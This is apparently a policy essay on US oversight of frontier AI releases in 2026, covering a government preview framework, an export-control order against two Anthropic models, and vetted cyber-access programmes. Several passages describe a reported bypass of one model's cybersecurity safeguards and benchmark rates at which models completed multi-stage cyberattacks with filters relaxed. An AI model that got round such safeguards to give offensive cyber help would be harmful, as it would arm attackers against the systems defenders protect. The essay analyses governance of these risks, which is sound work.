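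Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, and Axios's sources did not know whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. If Britain's AISI is a trusted partner, the White House's reported request in September that American officials test new models first would match the order of access in section 3. Nobody involved has publicly connected the request to section 3.

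### GPT-5.6: a staged release before the framework existed

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is the clearest public example of the government influencing who gets a new model first. Officials were still drafting the framework at the time, so the episode does not show how the finished procedure works.

OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone at once, but on 26 June it began a limited preview instead. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and "at their request" was starting with a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and promised general availability as fast as possible.

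Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that it only sent officials a list. But O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, that OpenAI said only customers approved by the administration could use the model. OpenAI also said that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". It would have less reason to object if it only had to send a list, so the Associated Press account is probably more accurate.

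David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also disliked the restriction. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes his warning that the United States would deviate from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". The delay was short. In a report that Conner quotes, Axios wrote on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day.

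The partner stage therefore lasted 13 days. These days would not have counted towards the 30-day limit, which covers only the period before partners get the model. A developer that agreed to the full 30 days could still be asked to wait again once its partners had access, and the order does not limit how long that second wait could last.

It is not publicly known how long the government had access to GPT-5.6 before 26 June, or whether officials used the model themselves or only saw a presentation. There is no sign that OpenAI gave anyone the weights. As far as we know, the company held the model throughout and could have cut off any partner's access.

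### Gold Eagle and the list of partners

Section 2 of the order also created a cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the White House launched in July as Gold Eagle. If several companies use powerful models to scan the same software, they will find many of the same flaws and may overwhelm its maintainers with reports. The clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, checks the flaws and helps decide which to patch first. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes this work at some length but doesn't mention approving anyone's access to a model.

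The same week, CNBC reported a much larger role for Gold Eagle. According to Quartz's (2026) summary, the clearinghouse would decide which partners could join the launch of a new model. This would cast doubt on Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, through which the companies had picked security partners themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

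The evidence for CNBC's claim is fairly weak. The Next Web says CNBC's report had two anonymous sources, but attributes the part about Gold Eagle to one of them. Formally, the clearinghouse has no authority over access, and the joint selection of partners comes under section 3. Still, Treasury, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director have roles in both, and anyone coordinating scans needs to know who has the scanning models. A source could easily have described the two overlapping jobs as one programme.

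The denial is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public statement that a government request led to the timing and scope of the GPT-5.6 release. The denial and the statement can both be true only if OpenAI was free to refuse the request.

### Licensing in practice, or a request?

Conner argues that developers are not really free to refuse. He grants that no single step amounts to a licensing regime, but he thinks the steps together have the effect of a licence, because the administration now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and signals when the public may have it. He attributes the compulsion to the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which used export controls against two Anthropic models. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and Conner thinks it had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic.

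Conner also worries that a president could abuse a secret process. For example, the administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested release its own. Conner has no evidence that either of these hypothetical cases has happened, but he argues that outsiders might never find out if one did. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

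The Center for American Progress is left-leaning and often criticises Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute makes a similar complaint. Quoted by Nolan, he calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Mondaq's milder commentary says participation could become close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and reputational damage.

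The fact sheet issued with the order, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the framework as voluntary and says that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Section 3 of the order says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines the preview or releases a model on the second day.

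This clause protects developers less than it may seem to, because it only stops officials from using *this section* as authority for a licence. It does not limit the government's powers under other laws, including export controls. Conner calls the administration's conduct a stark contradiction of the order. That is too strong as a legal claim, because the Commerce Department acted under a different power. A developer weighing a request still has reason to fear that power.

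It is harder to show that the government punished Anthropic for refusing to cooperate with a preview, because the framework did not exist on 12 June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the government's grounds as concern about technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. The case shows that the government was able and willing to stop a release, but not that declining the preview leads to the same treatment.

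In one way the arrangement is worse for a developer than a licence. A company with a licence can normally go ahead and has some claim against the government if officials change their minds. The order does not guarantee that a model that has been through the preview is safe from later restrictions. The framework may contain such a guarantee, but any guarantee there is also secret.

"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how GPT-5.6 reached the public, and possibly of how the largest American developers now expect to launch their strongest closed models. It is too broad for the whole industry, because the framework reportedly leaves out open models and many companies with less advanced systems. The best test would be whether a developer could refuse a request and release its model anyway without consequences. There is no public example of a developer doing this, or of one being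 punished after openly refusing.

### Independent assessors and published criteria

On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed two changes that would keep the order's basic design. In the group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. She also objects that there are no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so nobody can tell whether a company qualifies.

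Her first proposal would bring in federally funded research and development centres, which work for government agencies under long-term contracts. The Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) would choose qualified centres to act as third-party assessors. Her examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and relevant staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers they assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for government use.

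This would be an improvement if the worry is technical error. An assessor could find that a benchmark overstates a model's abilities, or that testers ran it badly, before the NSA director relied on the result. But Conner is afraid of the government, and the centres' independence from developers doesn't address that fear. The department that would choose the assessors includes the NSA and has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. An assessor could disagree with the NSA without the public or the developer ever hearing about it.

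Adding an assessor also takes time, as Liu acknowledges, and the preview lasts at most 30 days. Adding one would give another institution access to an unreleased model, so the terms on confidentiality, logs and deletion would have to cover that institution too.

The second proposal would have NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This answers more of Conner's objection. If the criteria favoured operators of power grids and hospitals, for example, the government would find it difficult to explain why one political party qualified and the other did not. A rejected applicant could at least compare itself with the published criteria, but the disclaimer in section 5 would prevent it from using the order to challenge the decision. The public could not check the choices unless the government also published the list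 of partners.

The September accord does not fill these gaps. Its signatories agreed to work with outside auditors, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not name a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. The auditors examine whether a company's own safety controls work, not whether the NSA classified a model correctly or whether officials chose partners fairly.

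Neither of Liu's proposals deals with informal pressure. An official could still call a developer and ask it to delay a launch without saying what would happen if it refused. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Some developers may not welcome more explicit compulsion, but a company could at least see the order against it and contest it. Until Congress acts, the government's strongest demonstrated power over a released model is the one the Commerce Department used on 12 June.

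## The 2026 export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a government licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. Export controls normally stop goods and technical secrets from leaving a country, but here the government used them to end access to a service whose users had never received the model weights.

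### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against misuse for tasks such as finding software flaws. Mythos 5 was a restricted release with some of those safeguards lifted.

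Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick required an "individually-validated license" before any export and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a note by the law firm Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could in principle have applied for licences, but not within 90 minutes, and licensing would hardly have been practical for a product that it says had reached hundreds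 of millions of people.

Anthropic also could not easily have blocked only foreigners. An API key identifies an account, and an internet address suggests where a request comes from, but neither shows citizenship. Anthropic needed a licence to serve a Canadian engineer in Chicago, unless she had permanent US residence, but not to serve her American colleague. Many requests also come through other companies' coding tools or sales platforms, so Anthropic may never deal with the user directly. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, accepts that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality. A complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, as Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

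On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", listed in an annex, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) places this letter one week after the first, but the dates are two weeks apart. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, so the version with fewer safeguards came back before the more guarded public version. This makes sense if the department cared more about who used the model than about what the model would refuse to do.

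Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. In a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to an evaluation by the department's export-control bureau of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. (Diversion means a controlled item reaching someone who should not have it.) DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had first agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that the company had also added safeguards against the weakness that led to the order. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

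Lutnick's explanation was that the risk had changed. He did not concede that the department had lacked the power to impose the controls.

### A private letter with two legal grounds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, normally publishes rules and lists so that exporters can see what needs a licence. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies the company that a particular item or transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new rule. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

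Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not have to. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that BIS needs no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments to issue an "is informed" letter, although those departments review applications for export licences.

The first of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. A frontier model could plausibly count as one, but the section also provides for consultation between agencies and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed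 that process. Kessler's later answer was about "is informed" letters in general, so it does not settle whether a letter that also relies on section 4817 must meet that section's conditions.

The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. The section lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says that officials feared the models would reach such users.

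Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give that fear a factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to base a worldwide licence requirement on a rule about specific countries. The government could reply that a ban on users in China and Russia would be easy to evade, because an intelligence service can open an account through a front company in a friendly country. This is a decent practical argument for a wider control, but it is less persuasive as a reading of a regulation based on a list of countries. It also hardly explains why Anthropic's own foreign engineers needed a licence.

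### Is remote use an export?

If Anthropic sent the weights of Fable 5 to a laboratory in Toronto, it would plainly be exporting them. Under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology. It is much harder to say whether letting a foreign customer only ask the model questions is also a release.

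Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling the weights, particular outputs, and any use of the running model. The weights fit export law best, because whoever gets them gets the technology. But a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them, and Rozenshtein points out that these might include the researchers needed to fix the problem. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted the company's foreign employees for Mythos 5. His legal case was strongest against these employees and weakest against the public, yet the public had to wait longer, for Fable 5.

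For ordinary users, much depends on what counts as a "release". According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, BIS said in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but does not see the weights, architecture or source code, so it is difficult to identify anything Anthropic has released except the answer.

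BIS had previously taken the same view of other software. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Businesses have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026. An agency can change its interpretation, but American courts usually expect it to acknowledge and explain the change.

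The government might answer that distillation can turn remote use into a slow form of copying. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities this way. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can work back from object code to source code. If that laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make remote use of a model one. I expect the government would say that distillation works at a larger scale.

 

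That may well be true, but distillation produces a different model with some of the original's abilities, and the letter controlled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by name.

The government could also argue that export controls cover some of the models' outputs. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein argues that some of a model's answers could qualify, such as those that help someone build tools for cyberattacks. The user receives the answer, so it has clearly been released. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to produce. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also need to argue that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about the facts on that point.

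Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for software that is already widely available. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls this plausible, though it fits poorly with the claim that customers never receive the model. If using Fable is not a release, selling access to it has not published it either. The exception is a bigger problem for the government, because its theory implies that Anthropic had already released the model to a huge number of people by 12 June.

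### The weights rule and the Remote Access Security Act

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of certain advanced models on the export-control list. Although the rule was written specifically for AI, it did not cover models offered as a service. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The *Harvard Law Review* essay treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the government was not applying it when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian use Fable 5, while no enforced entry on the control list covered the weights of frontier models in general.

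Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would cover remote use directly by adding it to the Export Control Reform Act alongside exports and transfers. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* summarises the bill's definition of remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

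The bill is some evidence against the government's position. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and the Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access". Mayer Brown infers that Congress thought BIS needed new authority, whereas the letter seems to depend on BIS already having it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

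Even if the bill passed, Commerce would still have to show that a model is subject to export law, because the bill would let BIS control remote access only to items that already are. Mayer Brown says the Anthropic letter was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and did not refer to AI models.

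### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim that it "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously". The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that a small company could not make up the time it lost to competitors.

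Legion said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Anthropic had granted that right but could not honour it without breaking the export order, so Legion sued the government rather than Anthropic. It argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has shielded from some economic sanctions under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

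*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims, days after the government withdrew the order. Legion had little left to win, since Fable 5 was available again. The court never had to decide the legal questions, which could stay open through several more orders like this one. Because a letter can shut down a model in an evening and a lawsuit may take months, the government could withdraw each order before a judge rules. It may then never need to prove that remote use is an export.

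### The security case and the critics' reply

The government was concerned that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly brought the problem to the administration. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found the workaround, and that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Trump's former adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that the company refused. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks presented the export order as a reluctant last resort.

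Anthropic gave a very different account. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company also said that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a method that broadly defeated them. It believed no developer could yet achieve perfect resistance and warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry.

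One could compare the two accounts by testing the bypassed Fable 5 against other public models on the same tasks. If it did no better than GPT-5.5, restricting Fable alone would protect little. If it came close to Mythos 5, the government had good reason to act quickly, even if Anthropic was right that no safeguard is perfect. The four House members asked for this kind of evidence, including whether the department had judged every model by the same standard. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, and he named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. S&P Global's report of the hearing does not include any results from that evaluation.

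Kessler's answer also matters for the voluntary testing agreements. CAISI and BIS are in the same department, so a developer that lets CAISI test a model may be supplying evidence for a later restriction. Refusing would give the developer little protection, though, since in this case the warning reportedly came from a business partner. The order could also have obstructed testing abroad. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but as a foreign body it could have continued only under a licence or an exemption.

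Some critics object to using export law for this purpose. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can trace by serial number. That objection is strong for a file that anyone can copy but less convincing for a hosted model, because the developer's servers are a chokepoint, and Anthropic had cut off every user by midnight. However, the cutoff could not distinguish a Russian intelligence officer from an American accountant, or take back answers that users had already saved.

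There was less disagreement about whether the government should ever be able to stop a release. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic objected that the June order lacked a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write such a process into law. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step under existing law. BIS would publish the technical thresholds that concern it through a temporary category on the control list, so that other developers could see whether their models were likely to be restricted next.

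Kessler told the July hearing that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but he also made clear that the bureau could act without them. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. After that answer, declining the 30-day preview would be risky for a developer, even though the preview is formally voluntary.

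## Company programmes that lend restricted models to vetted users

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users conditional access to a more capable or less restricted model. The main programmes are for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills because both look for flaws in software. Members do not receive the model's weights, so the developer can end their access quickly.

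### From invitations to application forms

Anthropic at first chose its users itself. In April 2026 it had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public and instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, Anthropic, 2026). It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. A later version, Mythos 5.2, costs about a third as much.

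On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) justifies the expansion on the grounds that a successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Before joining, each had to meet security requirements that the announcement does not list. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* points out that Anthropic did not identify the new partners or their countries either. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

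Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. On 6 October it merged Glasswing into this programme and let other organisations and individuals apply to use Mythos. Existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier. They did not need new approval for models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

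OpenAI relied on applications from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes. Gend's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a vendor's blog post, says OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits. OpenAI has named US Bank and the security company Zscaler as participants, but its main descriptions of the programme do not give the total number of participants. Trusted Access is now part of Daybreak, a wider set of security products that OpenAI launched in May. Since August it has had two tiers, Blue and Red.

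The table compares the tiers as the two companies described them in late 2026. Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how a real attacker could get in.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | Users within a member organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | No default limit |
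| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Up to 75 |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, code review | Those an administrator enables |
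| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments and controlled research into flaws | Those an administrator enables |

### One model under two sets of safeguards

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, are the same underlying model. The same was true of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Much of the difference between the public and restricted versions is in the filters around the model, which Anthropic calls classifiers. Anthropic relaxes the cyber filters for verified security teams, to a degree that depends on each team's access tier. It can add or remove programme members without retraining the model.

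Anthropic compared the tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyberattack. The model attempted each challenge five times under each tier's safeguards. Help Net Security reports that without programme access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

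That last result, 68%, is almost the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives for the model with no safeguards, so the filters did not restrain a Red Team member on this test. Anthropic still blocks some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise it relies on choosing members well and noticing if one misbehaves. The test cannot measure how often Defense Access interferes with honest work, because the challenges were attacks that Anthropic wanted Defense Access to stop.

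OpenAI uses filters too, but it also trains separate cyber models. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed advanced requests, such as how to bypass a login or gain higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters. Removing the filters made little difference to these requests because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only under Red, completed 95.0%.

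OpenAI limited the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, a more recent flagship, by keeping its standard safeguards on for most people, including most Blue members. By late November, OpenAI's overview of Daybreak listed reduced refusals on Astra for Red members and for Blue users in a workspace that OpenAI had approved for Red. Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak and the user then turns it on for a request. The user's setting is off by default in Codex, OpenAI's coding app. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red for reduced refusals in every case. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs its own approval and accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses.

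Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program similarly offers vetted researchers reduced biology safeguards. The consultancy IntuitionLabs described it as invite-only in September, but by mid-November Anthropic was inviting researchers to apply. Approval for cybersecurity does not relax the biology filters. If a researcher lacks biology approval, the filters may redirect a question from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5, so two runs of one experiment may use different models. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact model and any switch.

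### Checks, permitted uses and monitoring

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individual applicants to show a government photo ID, and they may also have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and describe its security work. Red Team applicants must provide more evidence. A testing firm can offer, for example, a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw to the public CVE catalogue. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

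Anthropic also asks applicants to attest that they have certain security controls, which for Red Team include background checks and company-controlled devices. An attestation is only the applicant's word, but Anthropic can enforce some controls itself. For example, a workspace in its developer console stays inactive until its settings meet the rules on API keys. OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key, a small device with a login credential that cannot be copied to another machine. Members can lose access if their account no longer has a qualifying key.

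Both companies let members use the models only on systems the members own or have permission to test, and restrict sharing. The contract terms on OpenAI's application page let an organisation admit only its own personnel with a valid need. The organisation must report any suspected unauthorised use immediately. It must also cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on liability, if a breach of the terms leads to third-party claims. Government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to cover these costs are exempt. A separate government version forbids all offensive operations.

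In the upper tiers of Anthropic's programme, only people on the team named in the application may join, and every administrator counts towards the user limit. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose programme access until it is back under. A company that hires outside testers cannot add them to its own access, because the testing firm must submit its own application.

Vetted users need a second approval from Anthropic to use Claude in work for their own customers. A security firm may then use it to produce a report for a client, provided that the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model. The company therefore lets customers on its Enterprise plan run Mythos through Claude Security,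 which scans code they own and returns flaws and suggested fixes. These customers get some of the model's benefit but cannot ask it for an attack.

Anthropic requires members to let it retain data so that it can catch misuse. The default period for Mythos models is 30 days. Some customers are exempt, and a planned system will let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control while automated checks run on it. Anthropic restricts access through Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated warnings, which the programme normally requires. Joining OpenAI's Daybreak does not change whether a customer has zero data retention, but a customer that has it must set up an extra safety process before using GPT-6 Cyber.

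Much less is public about the original Glasswing partners. Anthropic's launch announcement includes no terms on logging, retention or suspension, though the partners presumably agreed to some.

Both companies can end access unilaterally. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's broader clause lets the company take any action it considers necessary for its services or business, including suspension without a refund. Anthropic's general terms, according to a copy held by the tracking site ConductAtlas, also allow suspension when the law prohibits serving a customer, as the June export order did. Members in good standing can also lose access to a model when its developer retires it. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027.

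### A power company loses access after three months

Suppose a regional power company wants to scan the software that runs its substations. Under Anthropic's rules it would normally join Defense Access, because operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a company for the top tier. It verifies its business, enables the programme for its security team and spends three months scanning its own code with Mythos 5.2. The model finds 400 flaws, and the company's engineers fix 100. The company then starts scanning smaller utilities' software for a fee without asking for approval. Anthropic discovers this and removes the company from the programme.

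The company still has its reports on all 400 flaws, the suggested patches and any code that proved a flaw was real. Its staff still know which prompts worked and which parts of the software were weakest. Anthropic's guide to the programme contains no instruction for members to delete their results. Under an archived version of Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer owns its outputs, "subject to Customer's compliance" with the terms. A company removed for a breach would still have the files on its disks, but it might have a weaker legal claim to some of them, particularly those from the scans it sold.

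The company loses the ability to ask the restricted model anything new. It can't use Mythos to check whether a patch for flaw 101 works, or to scan the next version of its software. It can still use Anthropic's public models to review code and look for flaws in its own source code, but they may refuse to help an engineer prove that a flaw is exploitable. If the company has an Enterprise plan, it might still be able to run Mythos scans through Claude Security, but Anthropic has not said whether removal from the programme ends that access too.

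The list of 300 unfixed flaws is the most sensitive material the company keeps. An attacker who stole it would not need Mythos to find the flaws, and cancelling the company's access to the model does not protect the list. Anthropic may also hold some of the same information for up to 30 days, because its logs contain the company's prompts and the model's answers.

### What the programmes have found so far

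Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only a limited number of partners answered its survey. ETV Bharat puts the number of partner reports at 33. The total is a rough count because partners classified their findings differently, and the partners who responded may not be typical.

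Some individual findings are easier to check. Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The maintainers have fixed it. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped OpenAI find a serious flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Google fixed it and gave it a public number, CVE-2026-15903. It is hard to say how many of these flaws other tools or people would have found anyway, but the one in OpenBSD had been there for 27 years.

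Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released by October, compared with about 135,000 flaws. A single patch may fix several flaws, and the partners' reports are incomplete, but the gap is very large. Anthropic acknowledged in June that verification, disclosure and patching had become the bottleneck. It also expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The programmes give defenders a head start, but much of its value depends on how many patches they can install before other companies have such models.

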